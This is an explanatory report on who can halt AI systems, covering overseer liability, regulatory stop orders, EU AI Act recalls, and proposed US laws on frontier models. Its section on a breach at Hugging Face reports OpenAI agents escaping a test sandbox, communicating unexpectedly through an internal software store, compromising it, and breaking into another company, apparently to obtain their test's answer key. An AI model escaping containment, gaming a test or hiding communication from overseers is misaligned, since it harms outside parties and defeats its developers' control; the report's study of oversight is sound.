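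Htin would place the burden on the companies. An organisation using AI would have to design the work around what people can actually do, and train them on how the system fails. A developer would have to show that it had followed a recognised process for managing risks. If it couldn't, and an unexplained harm occurred, a court would presume negligence. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures. This seems fairer than expecting constant vigilance from one employee, but treating compliance with a standard as good evidence of reasonable care is risky. A developer could produce extensive risk assessments without managing the risks well, just as an office can obtain a reviewer's signature without a careful review.

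The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a related test for Spain and France, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). A court would ask whether the operator had a material capacity to control the process and whether they used it. That capacity consists of relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene.

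Under this test, the benefits officer could reasonably be blamed for approving a single hold without opening the file, but hardly for wrongful holds across the office.

To establish liability, a claimant would have to show both that oversight was poor and that it caused the loss. Causation is difficult to prove when even a careful reviewer misses many errors. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates a person for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. If a proper review would have had a 40% chance of preventing a €1,000 loss, a court might award €400.

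Liability would also not pass automatically to the employer or developer when the operator lacked control. A court would have to determine who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions. In the benefits office, this could be a manager who had cut review times or a supplier who had changed the threshold without telling anyone. This approach avoids replacing one convenient defendant with another, but a claimant may struggle to find out who made the decisive choice. Silva Urdaneta therefore considers records of the process essential evidence. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act could help a court decide what reasonable care required, although breaching them would not by itself establish civil liability.

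Both proposals would need courts or legislatures to adopt them. They also deal mainly with who pays for the harm, so an overseer who owes no damages may still face discipline or prosecution. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been watching a television programme, but federal investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its safety drivers paid attention.

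### Does the evidence also count against authority to halt?

Green's critique is about people who judge one output at a time, and it supports giving someone the authority to withdraw a system. Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that is too flawed to use without frequent overrides, or stop using it if it can't be improved. Green would also require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and to obtain public approval.

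The heart-sound trial also points to evidence that someone with this authority could use. Half of the physicians recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's. Those answers stayed about as accurate while the AI got worse, so the two must have disagreed much more often by the end. A hospital that counted the disagreements could have seen that something was wrong, even though most of the physicians did not. Cognitive forcing failed to correct individual answers, but it might work well for detecting a faulty system.

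The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work this way. In its hiring example, software transcribes what applicants say and an AI module then evaluates them, but the transcription makes more errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Other staff, who look for problems across the system, can stop the module for all applicants.

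Wrongful reversals added many errors in the earlier calculation, but they are a smaller objection to the authority to suspend a system, because suspension doesn't require anyone to reverse decisions one by one. A mistaken suspension can still add errors. If the system gets 5% of cases wrong and staff working by hand get 8% wrong, suspending it adds 30 errors per 1,000 decisions made while it is off.

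Other findings count against both kinds of authority. A halt that depends on a warning from front-line staff may never happen, because most of the physicians gave no such warning. According to the EDPS, the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A manager with the power to suspend a profitable system would be tempted to do the same, and job protection would help only a manager who already wanted to stop the system.

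Loss of skill may be an even bigger problem for halting a system than for reviewing it. A reviewer who is out of practice misses some errors, but the system keeps working. If the benefits office suspends its software after five years and nobody remembers how to assess a claim by hand, payments stop, which is not a safe state. The regular practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for overseers would also keep manual assessment available as a fallback.

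People with the power to intervene also need to know what is happening. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators promptly overrode the automatic safety system by shutting off emergency pumps it had started. They thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Elish explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and that the reading the operators relied on was misleading.

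## Which public bodies can order an AI system switched off, and have they done so?

Courts, data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies and vehicle licensing bodies can intervene when nobody inside an organisation stops a faulty AI system. All of them have restricted or banned AI systems, mostly under laws that don't mention AI. California's vehicle regulator acted six days after a dangerous freeway incident, while a Dutch court took 22 months to rule on a welfare-fraud system. The EU AI Act adds a recall procedure for AI systems, but no authority is known to have used it yet.

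### A court ruling against SyRI

The Dutch government's SyRI system resembled the fraud score in the hypothetical benefits office. It linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the Minister of Social Affairs ran it when municipalities or other public bodies asked. The judges wrote in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that they could hardly imagine a kind of personal data SyRI was not allowed to use. The system gave people points for suspicious signs, such as renting several garages and registering several vehicles within a short time, and anyone above a preset score became a potential hit. After a further check by an inspectorate, the minister could send a "risk report" to the body that had asked for the search, and nobody told the person concerned.

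Civil society organisations and two authors sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The court rejected the two authors' claims as inadmissible, but four of the organisations won. They had to show that the law behind SyRI interfered with private life without striking a fair balance, in breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but not that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

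The state lost mainly because it kept SyRI's workings secret. It did not disclose the risk indicators or how it had tested them, so the judges could not check whether SyRI discriminated. They saw a real danger that it did, since the government had used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. SyRI included a human check for false positives, but the court found this insufficient because the final selection method was secret and the people affected never learned the result.

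On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect on the four organisations and the people they represented. It dismissed the other claims, including requests to publish the risk models and destroy the data. The judgment removed the legal basis SyRI needed, which had much the same result as an order to stop profiling citizens. It contains no such order, although Privacy First, one of the successful claimants, writes that the court told the government to stop immediately. The judgment was enforceable at once, and the government did not appeal.

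Courts can act faster than this. A claimant can ask for an interim injunction, which may take effect within days. They usually have to show that they have a good case and that waiting for the full trial would do serious damage. This would be hard for someone who doesn't know that a system has flagged them.

### Data protection orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data protection authorities in the EU can halt an AI system without going to court. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them limit or ban an organisation's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. They can start a case themselves or act on a complaint, but they need grounds under the GDPR. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, which often includes personal data, so a ban on processing that data effectively switches the chatbot off.

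Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and was worried about the lack of age checks. Its president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the full board ratified it nine days later. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

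OpenAI's managers met the authority's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023) set out nine measures for OpenAI to take. The authority agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had completed seven of them, which were due by 30 April. These included explaining how it used personal data in training, letting people object to that use, correcting or erasing false information about people, and asking users their age. The other two measures, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, were due in May.

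DW reported that ChatGPT returned at the end of April with clearer privacy information and new rights to opt out. The ban had lasted about four weeks. It seems a good model for a halt, because OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do to get the ban lifted.

In the same case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment and so became OpenAI's lead regulator. The court held that the Garante should then have handed over the unfinished case. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, and its ruling did not concern the 2023 ban.

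An Italian authority that wanted to halt ChatGPT today would normally have to work through its Irish counterpart. In an emergency, however, the GDPR allows any national authority to take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

The order against the Chinese company DeepSeek was even faster but achieved less. The Garante asked DeepSeek about its chatbot on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limitation with immediate effect. The Garante found, among other things, that DeepSeek had given inadequate answers, had not properly explained its legal basis for using people's data, and stored that data in China in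 breach of the GDPR's safeguards. DeepSeek had sixty days to appeal to an ordinary Italian court, while a company based in Italy would have had thirty. Unlike the second ChatGPT order, this one listed no steps that would let the service return.

DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy on the day of the order. Longo later reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website and already downloaded copies of the app remained available. The Garante had no legal basis to make internet providers block the service.

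### Consumer protection settlements

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring cases against companies for unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. A company that contests the case can eventually appeal to a federal court, which may take years. A company that settles gives up its right to appeal, and the settlement becomes binding once the FTC or a court approves it.

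The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled such a case in December 2023. It had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in largely Black or Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC also said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

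The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid also agreed to stop using any other biometric surveillance system whose risks it could not control, which made halting such a system a duty the FTC could enforce rather than an internal decision.

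Rite Aid, which disputed the allegations, had already stopped using facial recognition in 2020. The ban came more than three years later, so it prevented the system's return but did not help customers whom staff had already accused. It could still have deterred other shops.

A consumer protection settlement can also leave a system running. Italy's competition authority (AGCM) investigated DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could make things up. In December 2025, the authority accepted DeepSeek's promises to display warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use and try to reduce such errors (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out.

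One Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and eleven months later another negotiated improvements to the service for those same users. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that a third, the communications regulator, argued that the matter fell under its own powers. The authorities were applying different laws, so their decisions did not strictly conflict, but Italian users could reasonably be unsure whether DeepSeek was supposed to be available.

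### Recalls and permits for driverless cars

A product recall usually starts with the manufacturer. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the federal road safety agency within five working days and repair it for free. The agency can also order a recall after investigating and hearing from the company, which can contest the order in court. Companies can often fix software remotely, so a recalled car may stay in use throughout.

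Waymo, the driverless taxi company, paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones. Its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

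Companies need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on the state's roads. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incursions. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101.

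The order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its taxis continued to run on city streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has set no timetable for its review.

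The DMV had taken stronger action in 2023 against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her. The car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

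Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. The DMV told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 and the service never returned.

A company can challenge a permit decision at a hearing and then in court, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. This helps explain why the DMV could act much faster than the Dutch court. A company with a permit has to keep satisfying the regulator that its cars are safe, whereas SyRI's opponents had to persuade judges that a law was invalid. The benefits office doesn't need a permit to run its fraud score, so nobody can stop the score by suspending one.

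### The AI Act's recall procedure

Article 79 of the EU AI Act extends the product-safety approach to software such as the CV ranker in the supermarket example. Suppose the recruiter's findings about career gaps reach the national market surveillance authority. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the software presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the software complies with the Act. If the software does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Under the EU's general rules on product surveillance, the company has at least ten working days to comment before such an order, unless the matter is too urgent.

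The company then has at most fifteen working days to act. If it does too little, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning sales of the software in its country or ordering a recall. The authority also informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the software too. Otherwise, the Commission decides whether it was justified. The company can challenge the national order in that country's courts.

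The fifteen-day limit starts only after the authority has finished its evaluation, and the Act sets no fixed deadline for that evaluation, so the whole procedure may take much longer than fifteen days. An authority with few technical staff could spend months testing a CV ranker while the supermarket chain kept using it, unless the chain met its own duty to suspend use.

Authorities have had these powers for only four months. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the easiest targets for now are systems that the Act prohibits outright. The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, and the ninth, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, will be illegal from December 2026. Other countries have only 30 days to object to an order against these practices. An app that "undresses" people in photographs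 would make a fairly simple first case, because the authority would not have to judge the quality of its human oversight. The Garante has already used data protection law against one such app, Clothoff, ordering it in October 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Time to the halt | Legal ground | Did the system return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | 22 months from the lawsuit, and six years after the SyRI law took effect | Right to private life | No |
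| ChatGPT, Italy | 10 days after the data breach | GDPR | Yes, after about four weeks, with new privacy information, rights to object and an age check |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 2 days after the authority's first questions | GDPR | The website never went offline, and the order set no conditions for a return |
| Rite Aid, United States | Up to 8 years before the company stopped, and 3 more before the ban | Unfair business practices | No; the chain closed its last stores in 2025 |
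| Cruise, California | 22 days after the pedestrian's injury | Unsafe cars and misrepresented information | No |
| Waymo on freeways, California | 6 days after the incident on Route 101, and about 6 months after the first pause | Imminent hazard to public safety | The DMV first wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles |

These times depend on what counts as the first known problem. The Garante acted on DeepSeek before anyone had shown that it had harmed a particular Italian user, while regulators had known about Waymo's trouble with construction zones for months. Even so, the two systems that took longest to stop, SyRI and Rite Aid's cameras, both worked out of sight of the people they flagged, who had little chance of discovering the problem and complaining. By contrast, millions of people used ChatGPT, and a video of the Waymo car on Interstate 280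 circulated widely before the DMV announced its order.

### Are there really "very few" examples?

Sidney told Imminent that there are "very few" cases of institutions stopping AI systems they had bought. SyRI doesn't fit that description well, because the state's own inspectorate analysed the data and a court stopped the system against the government's wishes. Rotterdam and other municipalities are a better example. According to Privacy First, they had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. They hadn't bought it either, but they made the decision themselves. The Los Angeles police did buy PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, and dropped it in 2020 after years of criticism. They gave the cost as their reason, so it's hard to say whether they were exercising oversight or cutting their budget.

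The claim would be too pessimistic if it covered any public body halting any AI system. Besides the cases in the table, the Garante acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea for about two months in 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Perez's incident survey also implies that the system was stopped in about a fifth of cases, though in some of those the company presumably withdrew its own product.

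Sidney may still be right about public offices, since most known stop orders concern famous consumer products and hardly any concern software that a government agency bought to sort claims or applications. Some agencies may have quietly withdrawn such tools when a contract ended. Without a public register of withdrawals, nobody can say how often this happens or whether concern about harm was the reason.

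### The case against easy stop orders

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT ban. Output then recovered, and Italians made more use of tools for getting around the block. The ban therefore probably did little lasting damage to these programmers' work and gave little protection to anyone who got around it.

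Banning driverless cars could injure more people than it protected if passengers went back to ordinary taxis. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers do, a figure that Potter also reports. The company's figure covers all its driverless miles, so it may not hold for freeways. It is also weak evidence about rare disasters, such as a car hitting a road crew at full speed. The DMV's order fits this evidence fairly well because it covers only freeways. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

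Regulators also make mistakes. The Rome court found that the Garante had pursued OpenAI for nine months after losing jurisdiction. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. OpenAI never had to pay the fine, because the court had suspended it in return for a financial guarantee. A wrongful halt is harder to undo, because a small company whose only product goes offline for sixteen months, the time between the fine and its annulment, might go out of business before it wins its case.

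Due process is a related concern. One person ordered the ChatGPT ban, and OpenAI first met the Garante's board six days later. DeepSeek had about a day to answer the Garante's questions. An authority that can act this quickly could also punish a company for political reasons or under pressure from a competitor.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people, though they are often harder to identify than the users of a popular chatbot. Rite Aid's customers had no practical way to avoid a false match while its cameras were on. If the benefits office's fraud score wrongly holds up 50 payments a week, a 22-month investigation will leave almost 5,000 people waiting for money they are owed.

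A regulator who must decide before the facts are clear can compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the system is seriously faulty, *H* the net harm it does each day if it is, and *B* the net benefit it provides each day if it isn't. Halting it during the investigation does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If a system has a 20% chance of being faulty, a halt is justified only if the harm is more than four times the benefit. That could easily be true of a fraud score that might cause evictions, when the alternative is a slower check by hand. It is less likely for a chatbot that shows some users the titles of other people's conversations, although the Garante also had other reasons to act.

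A longer investigation multiplies the harm from a wrong choice either way, though it does not change which side of the formula is larger. This is a reason to let authorities act quickly and then make them review the order quickly, instead of demanding near-certainty at the start. A temporary order could expire after a month unless the authority renewed it with published reasons. The company would get a hearing within days and a list of what it had to fix. The ChatGPT ban came fairly close to this, since OpenAI had a meeting within a week and a list within two. In cases like the benefits office's, the office would also have to keep paying claimants while the software was off, because they cannot switch to another provider.

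## Who can halt the development or release of the most capable models?

A company that builds a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can stop training or running it whenever it likes. Governments have much less power over these models, and most of it begins only when the company offers a model to customers. Such power would have come too late in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI had kept for internal research helped break into another company's systems.

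### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's later technical report, models working as agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had not intended any of this. The California congressman Ted Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that the agents were after the answer key to their test.

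Signs of trouble appeared about two months before the breach, but OpenAI's staff did not halt the testing in time to prevent it. In May, OpenAI's agents began using an internal software store to communicate with each other, which nobody had expected. In early July, they compromised the store and caused an outage. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, dates the first probing of Hugging Face to 13 May and puts the number of agents at 1,200 or more.

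OpenAI detected the agents' behaviour, investigated it and ran its own response. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* indicates that Hugging Face knew it had an attacker before it knew who the attacker was. OpenAI also found other organisations whose exposed login details the agents had used. The public learned of the breach from an OpenAI blog post, which Cameron (2026) reported on 22 July in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

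It is less clear which authority OpenAI had to tell. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This clause might apply because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not escape, but it is debatable whether the agents deceived anyone.

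OpenAI could have stopped its own tests in May. A government with a power of prior approval could have refused to let the company run the research model until the sandbox was secure, and one with a power to issue stop orders could have intervened once the agents were loose. In practice, only OpenAI was able to act. Hugging Face might have asked a court for an injunction, but only after finding out whom to sue.

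### Who decides inside the company?

An engineer who runs a test can usually end it, but senior managers or the board normally decide whether to cancel a training run or a product launch. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. This power is unusual because a public official negotiated it. But it concerns release, and the research model that escaped in July had not been released.

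The staff who first notice a problem also have limited protection. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger. Like the EU AI Act, it protects reporting a danger more clearly than stopping the work. If an engineer had shut down the hacking tests in May and turned out to be wrong about the danger, they might have had trouble relying on SB 53.

Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a company pausing by choice. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment,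 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

The six-week training delay may not gain much time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The small figure is unsurprising because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and its competitors can keep training. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security, which matters even if another company reaches the same capabilities first.

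### Can outsiders enforce a promise to pause?

Amodei could end the pause at any time, and nobody outside Anthropic would have an obvious legal claim to stop him. In February 2026 the company dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in a public statement in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

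Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed at the White House on 29 September to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord allows for these steps to be made law later.

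In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who discovered an insecure sandbox could tell the committee, which would then have to persuade the company to act.

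State law can make some promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework and then ignored it, the attorney general could sue. But the company could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

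### From "full shutdown" to disclosure

California nearly went much further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and the operation of every copy and modified version under its control. The developer would also have had to describe in advance when it would use this ability, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

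Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Even under the bill, the developer would have made the first decision about when to shut down, though the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that bar and brought the law closer to California's, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

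Illinois has since enacted its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties give officials information they might use to seek a halt, but the power to order one must come from another source.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government has already used an export law to take two frontier models offline. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered people "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It did so late the same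 day, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The company's older models stayed available, so many customers had an alternative. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

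The order was a fast and effective halt, but it is a poor template for future ones. It was written to restrict foreigners, but it also cut off American hospitals, companies and researchers. Lieu calls it a "blunt trade instrument" and complains that the government had no defined risk thresholds or intermediate options. It is also unclear how well export controls would work against a model that never leaves the company's own computers. An order to keep foreigners away from OpenAI's research model might not have stopped American staff from testing it.

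### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request changes that bring the provider into compliance. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission may request measures to reduce that risk.

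If a provider fails to comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same rate as for breaches of the rules on high-risk systems. The provider can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

Before it acts, the Commission can demand documents, test the model through an interface or inspect its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. A scientific panel can alert it to a danger. The Commission's AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The provider has the same chance to comment beforehand as a company facing an order under Article 79. The process as a whole has no fixed deadline.

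These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, too late for the Hugging Face breach, and the Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to restrict or recall a model. The Act also generally does not cover research and testing on a model before its provider puts it on the market, and OpenAI's research model was not for sale. The Commission could ask about a commercial model involved in such an incident, but Article 93 gives it no clear power to halt an experiment in California. A recall would also work much better for a model that runs on the provider's servers than for one that customers have already downloaded.

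### A kill switch that might miss the breach

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, want to replace the improvised American approach with a statutory power. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Lieu introduced in July (Lieu, 2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

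Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would verify its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

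Lieu cites the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. The 13 July text covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that.

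The research model exposes another gap in the bill, which applies to companies that make the technology available to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI easily qualifies for its commercial products, but it wasn't selling the research model. Congress could fix both gaps fairly simply by covering internal models and any test that affects somebody else's computers.

The bill has two other omissions that would matter in any emergency. The secretary could issue an order only after an incident has occurred, even if testers had found strong evidence that a model would soon cause one. The bill also sets no conditions for switching a model back on, whereas in June Anthropic at least had a review to wait for.

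### Four proposals for blocking a model

Three other proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would create a regulator for frontier models within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican.

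MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. SAFE AI would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

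Politico published a fourth proposal on 16 October 2026, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

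| Proposal | Who may block a model | What justifies a block | Who decides first | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | The Commerce regulator | The developer has not obtained approval | The regulator | Before release, since the model cannot go out without approval |
| FRONTIER, as revised | The government | The model is dangerous; no binding federal standards define this | The government, using outside evaluations | When the government intervenes |
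| SAFE AI | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | The secretary, using the government's own tests | Emergency halts almost at once after enactment; most other measures after 18 months |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | The court | When the court rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred | The secretary, with court review later | At once, with no pause for an appeal |

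These differences matter most when officials are late or unsure. Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased while the regulator decides, so delay hurts the company. Anthropic's draft lets the company release the model while the government prepares its case, which leaves the public exposed to the risk in the meantime.

SAFE AI comes closest to covering OpenAI's research model because it applies to internal deployment, but the company could argue that a sandbox test comes before deployment. The embedded evaluators might help more than the formal rule, since they could have seen the agents using the software store in May and asked why.

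Under the draft, the government could also require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into training, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. No other proposal in the table gives the government such direct influence over training. But most of the measures involve an 18-month wait, which is very long when a company can train and replace a model in less time.

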